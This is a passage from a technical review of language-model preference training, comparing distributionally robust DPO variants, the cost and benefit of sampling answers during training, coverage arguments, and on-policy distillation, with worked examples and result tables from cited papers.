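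### The worst case over an ambiguity set

Write P for the distribution of the training data, z for one example and ℓ(z; π) for the policy's loss on it. Distributionally robust optimisation solves

min over π of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(z; π)], where U = {Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ}

The ambiguity set U contains every distribution Q within a distance ρ of the training data. The inner maximisation finds the Q on which the policy does worst, and the outer minimisation improves the policy on that Q. Setting ρ to zero gives ordinary training.

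The distance measure D determines which changes U contains. A KL ball contains reweighted versions of the data, so rare examples can become common but new ones can't appear. A Wasserstein ball is based on how far the examples would have to move, so it also includes slightly altered examples, such as a reworded prompt. A worst-group set divides the data into known groups, such as countries, and allows any mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the shift a model is protected against depends on the choice of set as well as its radius.

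For a KL ball, the worst distribution has a familiar form:

Q(z) ∝ P(z) · exp(ℓ(z; π)/τ)

This is the formula for the ideal policy, with the data in place of the reference model and the loss in place of the reward. A larger ball means a smaller τ and more extreme weights. Suppose the data contain four preference pairs. The DPO loss on each pair is −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to that pair's label.

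| Pair | p | DPO loss | Ordinary weight | Worst-case weight, τ = 1 | Best-case weight, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.905 | 0.1 | 25% | 9.3% | 39.7% |
| B | 0.741 | 0.3 | 25% | 11.4% | 32.5% |
| C | 0.497 | 0.7 | 25% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| D | 0.135 | 2.0 | 25% | 62.3% | 5.9% |
| Average loss | | | 0.775 | 1.409 | 0.409 |

The worst-case weights correspond to a radius of 0.32, and pair D gets most of the training. That is sensible if D represents people whom the data underrepresent, but harmful if D is mislabelled because somebody clicked the wrong button. The last column reverses the sign of the loss in the exponent, so pair D has little effect on training.

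### Dr. DPO and wrong labels

The best-known method in this family uses the last column. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to protect DPO from pairs whose labels are the wrong way round. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

L = −β′ · ln E[exp(−ℓ/β′)]

where β′ plays the role of τ. They describe this as optimising for the worst case, but their own example shows the opposite. With losses of 0.1 and 1.0 and β′ = 0.1, the first pair gets a weight of 2.0 and the second almost none. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, draw the distinction that is missing here: a pessimistic choice from the ambiguity set suits shifts that happen after deployment, while an optimistic choice suits contamination already in the data. By that classification, Dr. DPO is optimistic.

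At the default setting, β′ = 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average p, whereas DPO averages −ln p. One pair with a tiny p can dominate DPO's average but barely affects Dr. DPO's. The weight on a pair's update becomes proportional to p · (1 − p), the same hump-shaped curve as KTO's, so Dr. DPO gives almost no weight to a pair when the policy strongly favours the response labelled worse. Worst-case weighting gives such pairs the most weight. With τ = 1, a pair that the policy gets wrong by a margin of 5 would count 148 times as much as one with a margin of zero.

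Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue after randomly flipping some of the preference labels. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the model's answer better than the dataset's preferred answer.

| Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | Dr. DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate |
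|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO also did better without any added noise, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the dataset. The accuracy gains are believable, but the win rates are less so, because its win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, and nothing in the theory explains why bad labels should help.

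### Protecting the worst-off group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for data in which each preference pair comes from a known group of people. The method minimises the highest DPO loss of any group. Training alternates between increasing the weight of groups with high accumulated losses and updating the policy using those weights. A correction for group size prevents small groups from being disadvantaged merely because they supply fewer pairs. The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, but the full name is safer because GRPO usually means group relative policy optimisation.

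Suppose 90% of the pairs come from a group that always prefers answer A and 10% from a group that always prefers B. Ordinary DPO learns a preference probability of p = 0.9 for A, which gives the groups losses of 0.105 and 2.303. Minimising the worst group's loss instead gives p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.693 for both groups. The minority's loss falls, but the average loss more than doubles, from 0.325 to 0.693, and the model no longer favours either answer. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by naming the group in the prompt so that the policy can answer each group differently, but the developer then needs to know which group a user belongs to.

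Their main test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They trained Gemma 2B with IPO, the DPO variant with a finite target margin, and with a group-robust version of IPO. Over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and it narrowed the gaps between countries. During training, it gave more weight to two countries on which the model had done badly before preference training.

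In simulations, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size captured much of the benefit when the groups differed mainly in size. It had no effect when groups of equal size differed in their preferences, because every pair then had the same weight. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn.

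### KLDPO and WDPO: robustness without groups

Xu and colleagues don't assume that anybody has labelled the groups. Their KLDPO applies the worst-case weights from the KL formula to DPO's loss. WDPO uses a Wasserstein ball, for which an exact solution is impractical, and approximates it by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

L = E[ℓ] + ρ · √E[‖∇_z ℓ‖²]

The gradient ∇_z ℓ measures how much the loss changes when the example changes slightly. The penalty therefore favours policies whose preferences don't flip after a small edit to the example.

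In the first test, the researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear, then scored it with a reward that shifted gradually towards anger. DPO did best when the test reward was close to the training reward and got much worse as the two diverged. The two robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, stayed stable. In the second test, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of quality measures, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

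Part of that second result may come from ordinary protection against overfitting. All the models compared were trained for four passes over the data, but in a separate test with the same base model, Xu and colleagues found that DPO did best after two passes.

### TPO: three shifts at once

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, split preference shift into three levels and give each its own radius. The mix of groups can change, the prompts within a group can change, and so can people's preferences between the same two answers. For the first, TPO reweights the groups. For the second, it searches for small changes to each prompt's embedding, its numerical representation inside the model, that raise the loss. For the third, it allows up to a share ρ of the labels to flip, which turns the loss on a pair with margin M into

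L = −ln σ(M) + ρ · max(M, 0)

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but TPO's loss has its minimum at M = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). This target margin is 4.6 for ρ = 0.01, 2.2 for ρ = 0.1, and zero for ρ = 0.5, where the labels are no better than random. TPO thus limits the margin, as IPO does, but its limit has a clear meaning, which is that the policy's confidence in a label should never exceed 1 − ρ.

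Jian and Yang tested all three shifts on a dataset of emotional text. They changed the mix of six automatically generated clusters, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and altered the reward that determined the preferences. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5 0.5B ranked pairs.

| Method | No shift, average | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.6% | 76.4% |
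| Dr. DPO | 84.8% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9% | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| TPO, preferences only | 85.6% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| TPO, all three | 87.0% | 85.3% | 79.9% |

Changing the prompt embeddings accounts for most of the gain. When only the mix of groups changed, it even helped the worst group more than group weighting did (80.4% against 76.8%). This suggests that it works as a general regulariser, and casts some doubt on the idea that each part of the method handles its own kind of shift. The older robust methods were also unreliable. On Llama 3.2 1B with all three shifts, plain DPO averaged 87.4%, ahead of WDPO at 86.7% and Dr. DPO at 85.5%.

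Both papers also report training Llama 3.1 8B on preferences from the same reward model, ArmoRM, and testing it on a public set of benchmarks. Their training prompts and settings differed, but the two DPO runs are a useful check on each other.

| Training | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2025 paper | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.01, 2025 paper | 75% | 22% | 36% |
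| DPO, 2026 paper | 75.4% | 19.5% | 38.0% |
| TPO, ρ = 0.005, 2026 paper | 79.6% | 20.7% | 38.0% |

KLDPO's large lead in the 2025 paper looks like the result of a poor DPO run, since DPO nearly matches KLDPO in the 2026 paper. TPO's 4-point lead on instructions is smaller and easier to believe. These benchmarks mainly test whether robust training damages other abilities, because they don't include a controlled preference shift.

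### What robustness costs

Most of these methods add a setting for the size of the set, and TPO adds three. Group robust preference optimisation has no such setting, because its set always contains every mixture of the groups. A developer can't determine the right size from the data, because it depends on conditions that the developer hasn't met yet. A developer who has a sample of those conditions can use it to tune the size, but could also train on it.

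Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that earlier methods use too large a set of distributions and so prepare for prompts and answers that will never occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows only the preference probabilities to change. If q is the share of judges who prefer an answer and the policy agrees with the majority, DPO-PRO trains as if the share were q − √(ρ · q · (1 − q)). With ρ = 0.1, a 70% majority counts as 55.5%, while a 99% majority still counts as 95.9%. It therefore discourages confidence mainly where judges disagree. The method needs several votes or a numerical score for each pair, and with a single yes-or-no label it reduces to plain DPO.

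They trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback with different amounts of label noise, and used a reward model to compare its answers with the preferred ones in the dataset.

| Method | No noise | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

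The largest radius gives the worst result on clean data and the best on very noisy data. But when 60% of the labels are flipped, most of them are wrong, so a method that learns less from them will also be harmed less. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, plain DPO beat all three versions of DPO-PRO on clean data, though only by 0.5 points in the closest case.

Outliers are the hardest problem, because a wrong label and a neglected minority both produce a high loss. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, warn that a few mislabelled examples can dominate training when the robust objective uses a KL ball. Their method, DoRA, trains classifiers to estimate how closely each answer resembles those that people prefer, and reduces the loss on examples that score badly. Adding DoRA to DPO raised the win rate on Anthropic's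 dialogue data from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama 8B. For Mistral 7B the rate rose only from 74.8% to 75.4%, a gain well within the variation between runs. The classifiers could also give an answer a bad score because it reflects an unusual preference, so the original problem remains.

Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the error in WDPO's and KLDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. The corresponding guarantee for DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times the data for DPO and sixteen times for the robust methods. These rates are upper bounds on the error, so a better proof might close the gap.

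### The four criteria

Distributionally robust optimisation changes only how much each example counts, so it matches the method it modifies on the four criteria. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) demonstrates this by applying one scheme to reward-model training, reinforcement learning and DPO. Within each batch, the scheme moves up to a share ρ of the weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. As in the standard methods, the reinforcement learning version has to generate answers during training but the DPO version does not.

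| Method | Avoids sampling during training | Learns from wrong answers | Copes with unbalanced data | Can use process supervision | Allows for a chosen shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robust DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PPO | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robust PPO | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reweighting is a standard remedy for imbalance, but it doesn't enable DPO to handle unbalanced data, because DPO trains on pairs of responses and reweighting can't supply missing pairs.

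The last column shows a property that Ji and colleagues' table doesn't include. A "yes" covers only the shifts in the ambiguity set, so Dr. DPO's "yes" applies to label noise but not to a change of users. None of these methods can correct an error that all the raters share, because reweighting the raters' judgments doesn't add any other source to learn from.

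## Is sampling during training worth its cost?

Sampling during training gives the model new answers to learn from, which reweighting does not. PPO, GRPO and the online forms of DPO all depend on this sampling, which takes a lot of time and hardware.

### What sampling costs

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems from GSM8K, using the same code and type of GPU for every method. The online method was a version of GRPO that sampled four answers to each problem. The last column shows the gain in accuracy over the starting model, in percentage points.

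| Model size | Method | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | SFT or DPO | 1 | 4 min | 0.07 | 14.4 |
| 0.5B | GRPO | 2 | 183 min | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 1 | 14 min | 0.23 | 23.2 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 1 | 20 min | 0.33 | 17.9 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 2 | 84 min | 2.8 | 26.8 |

For the 0.5B model, Li reports that GRPO cost 46 times as much as the offline methods, but this ratio compares clock times. GRPO also used two GPUs instead of one, so it took about 87 times the GPU-hours, and it improved accuracy slightly less. At 1.5B, GRPO was the most accurate method and took 12 times the GPU-hours of SFT. Each point of its 3.6-point lead over SFT took about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 0.01 for each point that SFT gained. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, even the 6.1-hour run cost only about $18, but ratios like these matter a great deal to a developer whose model is hundreds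 of times larger.

The ratios vary a lot, though. GRPO took less than half as long on the larger model as on the smaller one, so something other than model size, perhaps answer length, probably had a large effect.

Generation is slow because each token needs its own pass through the network, whereas training on a finished answer takes only one. GRPO also needs several answers per prompt, and in a fully online run, training and generation have to wait for each other's output. Liu and colleagues isolated the extra time by keeping the loss the same. GRPO took more than 12 times as long when the model generated answers during training as when it used a fixed dataset.

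Offline training on a model's own answers also involves sampling, but it happens before training starts. Li made the preference pairs from the model's own answers to the GSM8K problems, and the timings above cover only the training that followed. Sampling in advance is more efficient because every answer can be generated in parallel and the developer can reuse the dataset, but it still takes time.

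For models that use outside tools, the cost includes fees paid to other companies. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on an 8B model that answers research questions by searching the web. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, or roughly 350,000 searches at the listed price, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that training DeepDive, another research agent, online cost more than $4,300 in search fees.

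### How fresh do the answers have to be?

DPO spread in 2023 because it avoided the extra computation of sampling during training, but by 2024 several groups had found that offline training gave worse results. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), cited by Lanchantin and colleagues, found that DPO performed worse than PPO. Tang and colleagues, also in 2024, tested whether the gap came from the data, the loss function, the optimisation or the size of the model. Running DPO online closed much, but not all, of the gap with PPO.

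Offline DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues instead kept DPO's loss and varied only s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths and on chat. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

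| Training | s | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Llama also generated the answers in the offline pairs, but before training started. The gap between offline and online DPO is therefore due to when the answers were generated, not which model generated them.

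In maths, answers could be up to 100 updates old with no measurable loss. In chat, however, training was too unstable at s = 100, which is unsurprising because 32 updates already covered all 1,000 prompts. At s = 10, the AlpacaEval score stayed close to the online one, but the Arena-Hard score was 7 points lower, well outside the confidence intervals of about 2 points. With GPT-4 as the Arena-Hard judge, the difference was less than 2 points. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly, which the maths results support better than the chat results do.

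Choosing between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than how recently the answers had been generated. Online DPO did better on AlpacaEval, and GRPO did better on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. DPO trained on only two answers per prompt, but pairing every right answer with every wrong one made no substantial difference in maths, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's.

The chat scores may overstate the benefit. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and answers got longer as online training went on. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length. But a reward model and an AI judge can both give higher scores to other qualities that human users don't value.

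### What happens when the reference model moves too

In the maths runs, online DPO sometimes collapsed into very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed. Updating the reference model along with the generator made this less likely but also changed what the policy was learning.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show why. If each round starts from the last round's policy and solves the shared objective perfectly, it multiplies every answer's probability by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds the policy is proportional to

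π_ref(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y)/β)

which is the ideal policy for a penalty of β/K. In the worked example with β = 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.711 after one round to 0.948 after two and 0.993 after three. The KL penalty limits each round but not the total distance, and in the end the policy gives only the highest-scoring answers.

Kim and colleagues observed a mild version of this with REBEL, which fits differences between rewards by least squares. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts the part of the reward that the policy has already learned, was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The difference is only about a point, so the correction matters more for long runs. Keeping the original reference model throughout also solves the problem.

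### Coverage

Kim and colleagues argue that fresh answers help because each round of training improves the data for the next one.

Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem once in 1,000 attempts. A preference pair is informative only if one answer is right and the other wrong, which is true of about 2 in 1,000 random pairs. If training on those few pairs raises the success rate to 5%, 95 in 1,000 new pairs will be informative, and at a success rate of 50%, 500 will be. A developer who trains offline has to keep using the original pairs.

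Their measure of coverage, C, is 1 when the sampling policy matches the ideal policy. It grows when the ideal policy often gives answers that the sampling policy rarely gives, and it can't exceed the largest value of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) across answers. For the hard problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and β = 0.1, the ideal policy is right 95.7% of the time, so the largest ratio is 957.

The proof follows the distance r_k between the policy's parameters and the ideal ones after k rounds. With n pairs in each round,

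r_{k+1}² is proportional to C(r_k)/n

where C(r_k) is the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. A smaller distance means better coverage, and better coverage makes the next distance smaller still. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Leaving out constants and minor factors, reaching an error of ε takes

offline: C/ε² pairs

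on-policy: R²/ε² or C · ln(R/ε) pairs, whichever is larger

where R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy training about 3,900. Both need roughly C pairs before they can learn much. Offline training then pays for poor coverage again with every gain in precision, while on-policy training pays for it only until coverage improves.

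The offline figure is for a worst case that Kim and colleagues constructed. The on-policy result assumes a simplified class of policies, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a judge whose labels reflect the true preferences. It also requires each batch to be large enough to contain some good answers. Zhao and colleagues describe the same limit in practice. Online preference training depends on what the model generates, so it can't by itself teach behaviour that the model almost never shows.

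Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution designed to cover the possible answers well. A developer could in principle compute that distribution before training, although the present method has to solve a separate problem for every prompt. The result suggests that offline data chosen for coverage can replace some of the sampling during training.

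Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B to summarise Reddit posts for five rounds, with new answers each round, and trained another copy for five passes over the first round's answers. The first model, trained on-policy, kept improving, while the second levelled off after one pass and then got slightly worse. With Llama 3 8B on general chat, offline DPO had a win rate of 41.3% after three passes, while on-policy DPO had win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds.

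These curves fit the theory, but the amount of training data could also explain them. The reward model labelled new answers in every round, so the on-policy models learned from five times as many labelled pairs as the offline ones in one experiment and three times as many in the other. A fairer test would give the offline model the same number of distinct pairs, all sampled from the starting policy.

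### The reward model

Online training usually also adds a separate reward model to label the new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that the reward model explains part of the gap.

Iterative DPO did better than offline DPO from the same fixed set of preference pairs in experiments with Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data, where a larger reward model stood in for human raters. Offline DPO trains on the pairs directly. Iterative DPO uses them to train a reward model, samples new answers, selects the best and worst with the reward model, and runs DPO on the results. Its advantage is surprising because the reward model has no information about human preferences beyond what was in the original pairs.

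Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model from the same starting checkpoint as the DPO policy, with the same preference pairs and optimiser settings. The reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and was better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

The likely reason is that the implicit reward overfits more easily. A reward model has one small output layer that turns the whole answer into a single number. The implicit reward sums log-ratios over every token in the answer, and each log-ratio depends on an output layer that covers the whole vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues flipped preference labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise them, but the reward model did no better than chance.

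Their method, DP3O, brings the reward model into offline training. It scores the original pairs with the reward model and trains the policy towards

target = α + (1 − α) · p̂

where p̂ is the reward model's probability that the preferred answer is better, and α sets how much weight the original label keeps. At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, which treats every label as certain. In the worked example, an accurate reward model and α = 0 would make the policy stop at the correct gap of 1 between the implicit rewards of R and W1.

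The table averages each method's win rates against the SFT model and against the preferred answers in the dataset, for Pythia 2.8B.

| Method | Training time | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 h | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 h | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 h | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues say DP3O performs comparably to iterative DPO with 42% less training time. With correct labels, it closes about half of the gap but is still 4.7 points behind. Coverage could explain much of the remaining gap, and they accept that learning from fresh answers is probably part of the explanation.

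In the last column, where nearly half the labels were wrong, offline DPO gained little, but iterative DPO got worse in every round because it kept training on the reward model's mistakes. Sampling more answers helps only while the reward model can rank them correctly. This helps reconcile these results with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that online training against a reward model trained on the same pairs did much worse than offline DPO.

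### Human perception

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to KTO leaving out the part of prospect theory that says people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. In their example, a person facing a gamble with a 20% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $50 might treat those chances as 30% and 50%.

Some researchers argue that answers should appear in training as often as people perceive the model to give them. Answers sampled from the current policy match these perceived frequencies more closely than answers from a better or worse model, and the clipping in PPO and GRPO happens to reproduce some of the distortion in people's perception. If this is right, the source of the answers doesn't matter as long as training adjusts for that distortion.

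To test this, they compared training on fresh answers with training on a fixed dataset of other models' answers to the same prompts. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with fresh answers across the DPO, KTO and GRPO losses. The gap disappeared for all three losses with the same clipping and reference-model updates that Liu and colleagues added to KTO. These changes doubled the running time of offline GRPO, but it was still more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

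They also trained a 1.5B Qwen model on maths problems, sampling answers only once every 64 steps but taking 64 times as many each time. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on this schedule. The modified version reached 59.3% on MATH500 after 1,600 steps, the same as fully online GRPO. It needed a reference update every 12 to 24 steps, and updating at every step made the reward collapse.

The practical result is valuable but doesn't depend on the psychology. Liu and colleagues found that the fixed dataset has to consist of answers that already have a fairly high probability under the starting model. Training on the least likely quarter, in which the typical probability per token was between 36% and 70%, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. That is close to a requirement for good coverage. According to Kim and colleagues' argument, the reference-model updates, which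 brought most of the improvement, also weaken the KL penalty. Human perception is also an odd explanation for better maths scores, though Liu and colleagues suggest it may apply because the model reasons in human language.

### Cases where offline training holds up

In *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), online DPO did worse than offline DPO. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs of its own answers and tested it on Danish tasks such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. Offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied much more.

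They blame the reward model, which was trained only on English preferences. In online training, the policy can keep moving towards answers that the reward model overrates, whereas in offline training the reward model only scores a fixed set of answers. This explanation fits the results with flipped labels, but it can't be complete, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used a reward model that someone else had trained and still got large gains from online DPO.

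The comparison was also uneven, because offline DPO chose each pair from 64 answers and online DPO from only 16, and a larger set gives a better best answer. The difference in score is less than a point, in one language, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the result suggestive.

Another of their experiments tested whether it matters which model wrote the answers, separately from when they were written. Training EuroLLM on answers from a different, 3-billion-parameter model instead of its own reduced the average gain across seven languages from about 0.4 points to 0.2. So even in offline training it may help to use the model's own answers, although the smaller model's answers may simply have been worse.

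*OffSeeker* makes a stronger case for offline training, because searching the web makes online training expensive. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions by stronger models. They then had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, paired its two best attempts with its two worst, and ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The table compares the resulting model with WebExplorer-8B, a research agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

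| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent wins on three of the six benchmarks, so offline training can produce a competitive research agent. But the two agents had different training data, and most of OffSeeker's ability came from copying stronger models, with DPO adding only 1.0 to 3.9 points.

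Comparing the same agent before and after online training is more informative, and Zhou and colleagues list two such cases. The 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and rose from 35.0 to 38.0 on XBench. Online training can therefore add far more than DPO added to OffSeeker, though it doesn't always.

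Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search fees during training at zero, but someone still had to run the searches in the dataset. Questions of this kind took an average of 11.2 tool calls each, so 33,000 sessions would involve about 370,000 calls, roughly as many as the searches in 50 steps of GRPO. The saving comes from other developers being able to reuse the sessions.

### What developers do

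Large developers usually run several methods in sequence, as *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) shows for models released since 2022.

| Model | Released | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2) | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, online reinforcement learning with automatic checks |
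| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT, online reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on filtered answers, more reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | December 2025 | The same three stages as Tülu 3, extended to reasoning models |
| MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, on-policy distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | SFT, two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists |

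Meta avoided online reinforcement learning with Llama 3, but in every round it sampled new answers from the best models of the previous round. This report calls that batched on-policy training. With Tülu 3, Ai2 ran the offline stages first, since they need less compute, and sampled during training only at the end, on tasks where a program could check the answers. This order makes sense if coverage matters, because SFT and DPO make good answers common enough for the online stage to sample them.

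DeepSeek made online training the main stage. It first trained R1-Zero with GRPO and no SFT, then used it to generate reasoning examples for training R1. R1's training alternated between online and offline stages. The model learned better ways to reason through reinforcement learning, and SFT on filtered answers consolidated them before a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models.

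By 2026 developers wanted one model to be good at maths, programming and using tools, and training on all of them in one run had become expensive. Lambert and Timbers report that improving a model in one area eventually made it worse in another. Several developers now train a separate specialist for each area, usually with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and then combine the specialists by on-policy distillation. Different teams can work on different specialists at the same time, which helps large companies considerably.

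In on-policy distillation, the final model (the student) writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that area (the teacher) computes its own probabilities for every token along the way. Training then minimises

L = Σ KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_T(·|s_t)), summing over the tokens of the student's answer

where π_T is the teacher and s_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The KL divergence at that point is 0.405. To reduce it, the student has to move probability from the first token to the second.

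As in SFT, the student gets a target for every token instead of a single reward at the end. Because it continues its own text, as in online reinforcement learning, it also avoids the exposure bias of SFT.

On-policy distillation is also closely related to the shared objective. Its loss, averaged over the student's answers, equals KL(π ‖ π_T) for whole answers, and maximising J means minimising KL(π ‖ π*). Distillation would therefore give the student the same target as reinforcement learning if the specialist had reached the ideal policy for its area. In practice, the student will also copy the specialist's faults.

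Distillation still requires the student to generate answers during training, but it gets more information from each one. A single answer per prompt is enough, whereas GRPO needs a group. However, the developer has to train all the specialists and run them to score the student's text.

MiMo Flash V2 introduced the multi-teacher version in January 2026, and DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for V4 in April. Other developers have kept to older methods. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with successive stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, tool use and general tasks. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 but combined them by SFT on their answers, then applied a final stage of reinforcement learning.

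## Can the methods learn from wrong answers, and from questions with no right ones?

Many of the answers a model writes, whether before or during training, will be wrong. Ji and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 7,500 competition problems from Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and only 28,295 of the 150,000 answers were right. Rejection sampling discards the other 81%, while DPO, KTO, DRO and PPO use them to teach the model what to avoid. But making a wrong answer less likely makes other answers more likely, and those may be no better.

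### What each method does with a wrong answer

Each of these methods updates the model using a sum of terms of the form w · ∇ln π(y|x). A positive weight w makes the answer y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The table gives the weights at the start of training for the worked example, with β = 0.5.

| Method | Weight on R | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and rejection sampling | +1 | 0 |
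| DPO, one pair | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| KTO | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| DRO and PPO, V = 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO, one right answer in four | +1.73 | −0.58 |

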